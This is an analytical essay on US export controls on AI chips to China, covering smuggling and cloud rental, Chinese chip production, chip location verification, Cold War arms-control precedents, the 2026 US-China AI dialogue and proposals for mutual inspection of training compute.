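In early December 2026, Washington still barred sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips to China. Congress wanted to go further and write a ban into law. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban Blackwell-class sales for at least 18 months, cleared a House committee by 42 votes to 2 in January, over the objections of the White House's AI adviser. By December, negotiators had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill.

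### Smuggled and rented chips

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so estimates start from the cases that journalists and investigators uncover. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Epoch AI attributes about 1.12 million H100-equivalents to Chinese owners, excluding smuggled chips. If each smuggled chip equalled an H100, smuggling in 2024 would have added between about 1% and more than 25% to that total.

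Prosecutions are firmer evidence, although charges aren't convictions and prosecutors only find some of the trade. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* describes an American case from November 2025 over chips sent through Thailand and Malaysia, and another from March 2026 that allegedly involved billions of dollars of chips. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, $2 billion would buy about 64,000 H100s, or fewer if that total included whole servers.

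Ten thousand smuggled chips would hardly change the competition between American and Chinese companies. But they could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in nine and a half months, so smuggling on that scale would be serious if the aim were to stop every such run.

Enforcement has also been slow. In November 2026 the United States put Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, on its Entity List amid allegations that it had helped supply restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues, citing the New York Times, write that Commerce Department agents had investigated the company for months before the case moved to the Justice Department in late 2025. A department spokesman said officials had followed proper procedure.

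Until November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent advanced chips abroad legally, so they could use them without smuggling. In a January 2025 discussion published as ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, was a top customer of Oracle's and Google's clouds. He also said that Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies, and that this was about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

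The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rule could cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's licensed sales to China were running at about $10 billion a year in the October quarter. If Jefferies is roughly right, rented chips mattered several times more to Chinese companies than licensed imports. Nvidia doesn't expect its total revenue to fall, because other customers are waiting for the same chips.

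Renting also makes evidence of smuggling harder to interpret. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models suggesting that developers had trained them on Blackwell chips. Such patterns may identify the type of chip, but they can't show whether it was in Shenzhen without a licence or rented lawfully in Malaysia.

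The Cairo Review objects that Chinese companies with military links would never send sensitive work to a foreign cloud. This is probably right about secret data. But a company could train a general-purpose model abroad and bring it back to China, where the army could adapt it.

### What China makes itself

Estimates of Chinese chip production vary considerably. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. A 910C has about 80% of an H100's rated speed, so the plan amounts to about 480,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than half the computing power that the US government had approved for sale by May 2026.

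Some of this output used foreign silicon. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research organisation, reported in 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than two million pieces of processor silicon that TSMC had made for other companies, apparently without knowing where they would go. Each 910C uses two, so that is enough for about a million chips. The November 2026 rule makes it harder for designers in China and some other countries to get such orders past a foundry's checks.

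In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), Chris McGuire, a former US official who favours strict controls, estimated that the chips Huawei made in 2025 had about 5% of the total computing power of Nvidia's, and that this share would fall to about 2% in 2027. Huawei would make more chips each year but fall further behind, because Nvidia's chips were improving faster and Nvidia was selling far more of them. His forecast relies on Huawei's published plans, and Huawei isn't China's only chip designer.

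China's factories can't buy EUV lithography machines, so they print fine circuits with older machines, in more steps and with more waste. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype EUV machine that had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

### Similar models, unequal computing power

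In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. Epoch combines scores from many tests into one index and measures how long a Chinese model takes to match the best American score. Critics often cite the small gap as proof that the controls failed, and DeepSeek's releases in late 2024 and early 2025 did surprise many people in Washington.

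That argument has two problems. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to satisfy the 2022 rule and could sell to China legally until the bureau changed the test. Chip controls also can't prevent Chinese developers from learning from American models. Dodge and Hochberg consider it almost certain that DeepSeek used the outputs of Western models in training.

The more basic problem is that training one good model takes only a small part of a country's chips. Suppose one country has 10 million H100-equivalents and another has 1 million. Each can use 100,000 to train its best model and, with equally good methods, get the same test scores. The first country then has 9.9 million chips left for experiments and users, and the second has 900,000, so the first could run eleven times as many copies of its model.

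Real inequality seems to be on this scale. Epoch estimates that OpenAI alone was using 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than its estimate for all Chinese owners combined, although smuggled and rented chips would narrow the difference. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the chip embargo was a bigger problem for his company than money. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to less training computation.

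In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's V3.1 and found that a small OpenAI model performed similarly and cost 35% less on average. That comparison is now old, and the US government has a stake in the result.

This evidence does not prove that the controls caused the shortage or the seven-month gap. Nobody knows how large the gap would have been without them. The controls could account for all of it, if Chinese models would otherwise have been level, or none of it, if they would have trailed by seven months anyway. Even if the controls did not widen the gap, they may have limited how many people could use the models.

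### Finding out where a chip is

A chip can help to prove its own location. Brass and Aarne describe one method in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024). A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, while the server times the exchange. Light in fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so the greatest possible distance is

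200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2.

A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than about 1,000 km away. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make light travel faster, so extra equipment can't make a distant chip appear close. However, radio signals in air travel about 300 km per millisecond, so a very determined smuggler with a private radio link might reply in time from 1,500 km.

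Timing a chip's replies is accurate enough to show that a chip meant to be in Kuala Lumpur is not in China. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 1,900 km away, so if a server in Kuala Lumpur receives the chip's reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be in China. Hanoi is only about 130 km from the Chinese border, so a chip there would have to reply within 1.3 milliseconds. Ordinary internet connections often take longer than that even over short distances, so the server would probably have to be in the same city as the chip, perhaps in the same building.

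The test locates the secret key rather than the chip, so if a smuggler extracts the key, a cheap device in Malaysia can respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen. A chip can also fail to respond because someone has unplugged it, broken it or sold it. If 2% of a fleet of 100,000 chips is not responding at any time for ordinary reasons, the owner could lose another 1,000 without the change standing out much. Inspectors would have to visit and find the missing chips.

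Location checks also can't show who is using a chip, or whether they are training a model or running one. A chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents over the internet would pass every location check.

The Chip Security Act, which would make some form of tracking compulsory, passed a House committee in March but was not law as of 4 December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that leaders of both chambers and the last committee chairman whose approval they needed had agreed to include it in the defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, as it has every year for half a century. If it did, the Commerce Department would have to require a location or inventory mechanism for exported advanced chips. An industry group that included Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but Nvidia announced that week that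 foreign companies renting out its chips would have to run software that can report the chips' location.

The Senate also passed a bill in May 2026 that would pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines collected, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Paying informants looks more promising for exposing smuggling than for exposing secret state projects, because much of the smuggling passes through Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand, where informants run less risk than in China.

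### What CoCom achieved

Western governments have tried to keep technology from a rival before. CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, operated from 1950 to 1994. Its members, eventually Japan, Australia and most of NATO, agreed on lists of goods they would not sell to the Soviet bloc. CoCom was not based on a treaty and had no power to punish anyone. Members made decisions unanimously, and each enforced the lists through its own laws.

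Allies did not always comply with export controls, especially when they wanted trade more than Washington did. From 1952, CoCom restricted trade with China more tightly than trade with the Soviet Union, but Britain abandoned the extra restrictions in 1957 and others followed. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop a Soviet gas pipeline by forbidding European companies to supply equipment made with American technology. European governments, including Margaret Thatcher's, told their companies to honour the contracts, and Washington lifted the ban after five months.

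Companies cheated too. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union advanced milling equipment that could make quieter submarine propellers. An insider reported the sale, and after it became public in 1987, Japan toughened its penalties and the US Congress banned some imports from the companies, but the Soviet navy already had the machines.

The Soviet Union stole and copied technology it couldn't buy. From the early 1970s it built computers modelled on the System/360, which IBM had announced in 1964. Copying gave it working machines, but several years late, and by most accounts it fell further behind in microelectronics in the 1980s. Its economic system was probably at least as much to blame as the embargo.

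American leverage over allies is stronger today than in 1982, because ASML and TSMC can't easily replace American parts and tools. The temptation to use it is also greater, because licensed sales to China were only about 2% of Nvidia's revenue in the October quarter, while ASML has told investors that China will account for about 20% of its revenue this year. The third bill that negotiators attached to the defence package, the Match Act, would restrict more of the tools that ASML and its Japanese competitors sell to China. The version introduced in April gave allies 150 days to adopt similar controls before Washington imposed its own, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). Lawmakers have since replaced a ban on servicing existing machines with a licence requirement. A dispute like the one over the pipeline in 1982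 could happen again, although European companies would have more to lose this time by defying Washington.

Chip controls already put pressure on friendly countries. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, though it mostly exempts American companies there. Singapore is covered despite belonging to Pax Silica. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that shortly before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, which is information treaty inspectors would want. Leverage over chip supply may therefore work best on countries that want American chips and have no realistic prospect of making their own.

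### Delay, substitution and conduct

The case that denying China access to chips delays it is fairly strong. China has much less computing power than the United States, its developers complain of shortages, and Tencent's president said that the remote-access rule "sets everyone back in China". Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the "half-life" of the chokepoints is five to ten years. They don't define the term, but if it means the time American leverage takes to halve, between a quarter and a half would remain after ten years.

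It is harder to tell whether denying China chips also speeds up its own production. China was subsidising chip factories heavily before 2022, so the controls didn't create its ambition to make its own chips, but they did give Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Beijing's refusal to let in most of the H200s suggests it now wants to protect that market even while its companies are short of chips. If so, offering China more chips might slow its industry less than supporters of sales hope, because Beijing can refuse them.

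Chip controls can cause delay first and substitution later. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without controls China would import 2.5 million H100-equivalents a year and make 500,000, with its own output growing 25% a year. With controls, it imports only 500,000 a year, but its own output grows 50% a year. The controls reduce its yearly supply for almost five years and increase it after that. If they raised the growth rate only to 30%, the crossover would take almost ten years. In both cases, the benefit of the controls comes before the drawback, so the delay is worth more if governments use it for something.

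There is little sign that denying China chips has made it more restrained. In September 2026, while the controls were in force, China agreed to discuss AI and set up an incident channel, which is evidence against the Cairo Review's claim that the controls would block all progress on safety. But the agreement sets no limits, and nothing suggests that the controls produced it.

China has shown that it can apply pressure too. In September 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. The following month, China announced broad controls on rare earths. After the two presidents met, both governments suspended their measures. A notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) paused the American rule until 9 November 2026, unless officials extended the pause. A dominant power is supposed to be able to impose restrictions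 without facing retaliation, and Washington could not do so here.

Washington's frequent reversals have probably also weakened its leverage. A Chinese official deciding whether to rely on American chips for the next ten years would have to assume that this president or another might cut off the supply for reasons unrelated to China's behaviour. That gives the official good reason to prefer Huawei's chips, even if they perform much worse.

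Washington could still offer China chips in return for inspections and a limit on training. But the offer gives Washington leverage only while China wants the chips, and Beijing seems to have decided that it mostly doesn't want the H200. Washington would have to offer Blackwell chips or better, the chips Congress is trying hardest to keep out of China.

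## Will the strongest states accept limits and keep them?

If the United States offered China its best chips in return for inspections, each government would have to consider how the other might use the deal later. China could use the chips to catch up and then demand better terms, while the United States could use the agreement to keep China from ever catching up. Neither can credibly promise what it will do once the balance of power has shifted. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains how it can block a bargain that would leave both sides better off.

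Suppose the United States and China are racing for a prize worth 100, the race costs each of them 20, and the United States has a 70% chance of winning. Racing is then worth 50 to the United States and 10 to China, so both would gain from an agreement that split the benefits 65 to 35. A few years later, China's chance of winning has risen to 60%. Racing is now worth 40 to China, more than its share of 35, so it threatens to leave unless it gets a bigger share. It could push the American share down to 20, which is what racing would now be worth to the United States. An American government that foresees this may prefer to race at once, while racing is still worth 50.

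China fears the opposite, that a limit would keep it behind for good. Japan left the naval treaties over a ratio of five to three, and a freeze on chips would leave China with a much worse ratio. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, the former US official who estimated Huawei's output, thinks China is also close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers a more modest bargain. Each country declares its large training runs in advance and lets the other monitor them, but neither accepts a cap. He thinks even this is plausible only if neither side can be sure that a temporary lead would become permanent, because a country in the lead that expected a lasting monopoly would lose by warning its rival.

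### Why a strong state might tie its own hands

The political scientist John Ikenberry argued in *After Victory* (2001) that a strong state may accept limits in order to preserve its position. After winning a major war, it could create institutions whose rules bind itself as well as others. Weaker states would then have less reason to fear it or ally against it, and it would spend less on enforcement than if it tried to dominate them. If the institutions lasted, they would continue to serve its interests after its power declined. Ikenberry's main example is the order that the United States built with Western Europe and Japan after 1945. He thought democracies could bind themselves more convincingly, because other governments can watch their decisions and lobby them.

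The argument depends on whether the leading state expects its lead to last. Suppose acting freely would gain it 10 a year for the first five years and 2 a year after that, while an agreement would gain it 6 a year throughout. Over 15 years, acting freely is worth 70 and the agreement is worth 90. If the state instead expects to keep its lead and gain 10 every year, acting freely is worth 150.

A government that expects superintelligence has the most reason to want limits on frontier compute, but it may also expect the winner's lead to be permanent, which gives it a reason to race. The case for accepting limits is stronger if the government fears that nobody could control such a system, because then winning the race might be worth nothing.

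Randall Schweller, a critic of Ikenberry, argued that institutions don't restrain a state powerful enough to ignore them. In August 1971, for example, the United States broke a central promise of the monetary system it had helped design. Without consulting its allies, it stopped exchanging foreign governments' dollars for gold.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, its representative, presented the plan to a new UN commission in June. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy production, from uranium mining onwards, and inspect the rest. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the control system was working.

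The Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out the controls. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan got no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

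The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted the other to take the larger risk first. Under Baruch's sequence, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Even after destroying those bombs, the Americans would have known how to make more. Under the Soviet sequence, the United States would have given up its only advantage in exchange for a promise it couldn't check.

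The plan suggests that a leading state's offer to limit itself isn't very persuasive if its own sacrifice comes last. An American offer to relax chip controls after China had opened its data centres would have the same weakness. But the plan is an imperfect test of Ikenberry's argument, since Stalin was already building a bomb and might have refused any plan that stopped him.

### A treaty that exempted its authors

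The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, succeeded partly because it restricted the strongest states much less than the others. It allowed five countries to keep nuclear weapons and required all other members to do without them and accept IAEA inspections. In return, those members got a right to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

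In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Coe and Vaynman interpret the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as collusion between the superpowers. The United States and the Soviet Union both benefited from having few other nuclear powers, so they worked together to restrain the rest, including their allies. Inspections helped them see who was complying. On this reading, the superpowers didn't need to trust each other about their own arsenals, because the treaty didn't limit those arsenals.

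It worked fairly well for its main purpose. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975, but only nine have them today. The superpowers, however, kept building warheads until the mid-1980s, when the world had about 70,000.

The exemption caused resentment from the start. West Germany and others complained that inspections would burden their nuclear industries but not America's, so in 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civilian nuclear facilities to the IAEA. Other members gained real leverage only in 1995, when the treaty's first 25 years ended and they had to decide whether to extend it. They made it permanent at a conference that also set a goal of completing a nuclear test ban by 1996. Negotiators met that deadline, but the ban has never entered into force, partly because the United States and China have signed but not ratified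 it.

The treaty is therefore good evidence that two rivals can cooperate to restrict other countries, but much weaker evidence that they would restrict themselves. A similar bargain on AI would exempt the two countries where most of the largest training runs take place.

### Where Washington and Beijing stand

The first official talks on AI between the second Trump administration and China took place during trade negotiations in September 2026, according to Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the White House's account, and Mint gives the Chinese one. The two sides' accounts of this summit differ mainly in wording, but their accounts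 of the next one, in Shenzhen in November, differ in substance.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Terminology | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | China "respects" the American wording |
| Incidents | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for AI incidents |
| Military AI, November | No major operation without human involvement | AI must always remain under human control; no mention of military use |

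Neither September account explains what counts as an incident. That matters, according to the researcher Christopher LaRoche in the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, because if an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how Washington would convince Beijing that this wasn't an attack.

On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said he also expected the US and China to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command. He warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In September Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

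The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced they had agreed that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes only Xi's general remark about human control. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes the military agreement.

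Even if both presidents meant what Bessent described, their promise is unclear. Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. If approving the operation is enough, one signature could cover thousands of attacks by autonomous drones. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

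The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but it is unclear whether it took place. The two governments have not agreed to limit the chips they own or the models they train, and neither has accepted verification. The understanding on military operations comes closest to a limit, but only one side has described it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

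### What the companies have promised

Some of the pressure for restraint comes from the industry. In July 2026, a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" called for a slowdown, but it couldn't bind any company or government. In September, Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the first. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, according to the news agency ANI.

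Outside evaluators could make it harder for a company to hide a dangerous result, but they don't slow training. The second step would slow it, but it faces the commitment problem on a smaller scale, since a company that slows down may lose customers to one that doesn't. Competitors that agreed to slow down might also break antitrust law, so this step probably needs a government's help.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press and *Forbes*. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. Its audits might eventually produce records that foreign inspectors could use, but China would have little reason to trust an auditor it had no part in choosing.

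Muhammad Amir's *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, considers another idea from Anthropic, that companies and governments might agree in advance to slow or stop AI development when models cross certain capability thresholds. Amir thinks such a pause would fail because neither rival power could confirm that the other was complying. He prefers restraints that benefit a state whatever its rival does, namely direct communication in a crisis and human control over lethal force.

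His argument is convincing for crisis communication, because neither side wants to start a war by mistake. It is weaker for human control. An army whose drones have lost contact with their operators may gain by letting the drones attack anyway. Waiting for a person also takes time, and an analyst quoted by VOA says China's army wants AI so it can make decisions faster than its enemies.

### Starting with small steps

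States can reduce the commitment problem by dividing a large concession into small ones. If one side has to give up something worth 100 before the other moves, it could lose 100. If they take turns in steps worth 10, neither is ever more than 10 behind. Baruch's plan also had stages, but it left the American sacrifice to the later ones.

Incident reporting is an obvious place to start. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the US and Chinese governments would each first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He suggested that AI agents breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger for notification. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggests a similar agenda that starts with common definitions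 of serious risk, followed by deadlines for reporting, a list of what each side must share, and consequences for failing to report.

Governments could learn something about each other's honesty this way. If China independently discovered ten serious American incidents and the United States had reported nine of them, China would have some reason to believe later American reports. But a state sacrifices far less by reporting an accident than by giving up a military advantage, so a good record on incidents would be weak evidence that it would keep to a cap on training.

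Trial inspections would come closer to testing a real limit. Each country could open one commercial data centre to the other's inspectors and run disguised training jobs there to see whether the inspectors found them. If they found 18 out of 20, the estimated detection rate would be 90%, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be from 68% to 99%. The two governments would need to run more trials or agree to accept that uncertainty.

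Daley shows how hard that agreement can be to reach. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, not a technical calculation. The two sides disagreed on other points too, and the treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

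Daley also warns that better monitoring can make agreement harder. Records of chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's data centres are, and better AI tools would extract more from the same records. A government that fears this will release less data, which makes its rival less certain that the government is complying. Opponents of the agreement can then demand more intrusive inspections, and the fear of spying grows again. Daley wants the inspected side to be able to check exactly what inspectors collected, kept and passed on.

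Daley recommends joint technical tests before governments settle their negotiating positions. Scientists from rival countries spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the nuclear test ban's verification system. AI is changing much too fast for that timetable, so he proposes short rounds of tests that might begin with parallel national or unofficial exercises. The tests could start without a treaty, but they would also let a government appear cooperative while it kept building.

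### Two leaders under inspection

The United States and China could both control the supply of advanced chips and inspect each other. Each would allow sales of these chips only to registered sites, at home or abroad, and would open its own registered sites to the other's inspectors. A third country that hid a data centre would lose access to chips from both. If either the United States or China cheated, the other could stop trading with it, with Washington withholding its best chips or Beijing withholding rare earths.

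This looks strong against third countries. It would also avoid some of the unfairness of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, since the leading states would accept the same inspections as everyone else. But it works only if Beijing wants American chips enough to fear losing them, and Beijing's response to the H200 suggests that it might not. It also works only while at least one leading state wants to keep the limit.

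The two leaders might instead agree to relax the limits. Suppose a higher cap on training runs would give each leader benefits worth 20 but create dangers that do 100 in expected harm to the world, of which each leader bears 15. Each leader would gain 5 by raising the cap, while everyone else would lose 70. Neither leader would have reason to complain, since neither has cheated the other. Under the MIRI draft, only the United States and China can vote, so other members could not stop them.

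A combined arrangement could give third states a more predictable supply of chips, information about the most powerful AI projects, and a lower risk of a conflict between the United States and China or an AI system that nobody controls. These states would also have some bargaining power. Daley points out that a real agreement would need the cooperation of countries that host chips, cloud services and scattered training capacity. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea also supply equipment and parts that the United States can't easily replace.

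Using that power would be difficult. Taiwan and South Korea depend on American military support, so they are unlikely to cut off American companies. They could threaten to stop enforcing the limits on other buyers, but carrying out the threat would let more countries get the chips the agreement was meant to control.

Inspectors from third countries might be more useful. If they could visit American and Chinese sites and publish their findings without either government's approval, the two countries couldn't secretly exceed the cap together. Third countries could also refuse to make the treaty permanent. If it expired every five years unless most members renewed it, the United States and China would regularly have to show that they had complied. The non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had one such opportunity in 1995, but gave up future ones by agreeing to extend the treaty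 indefinitely.
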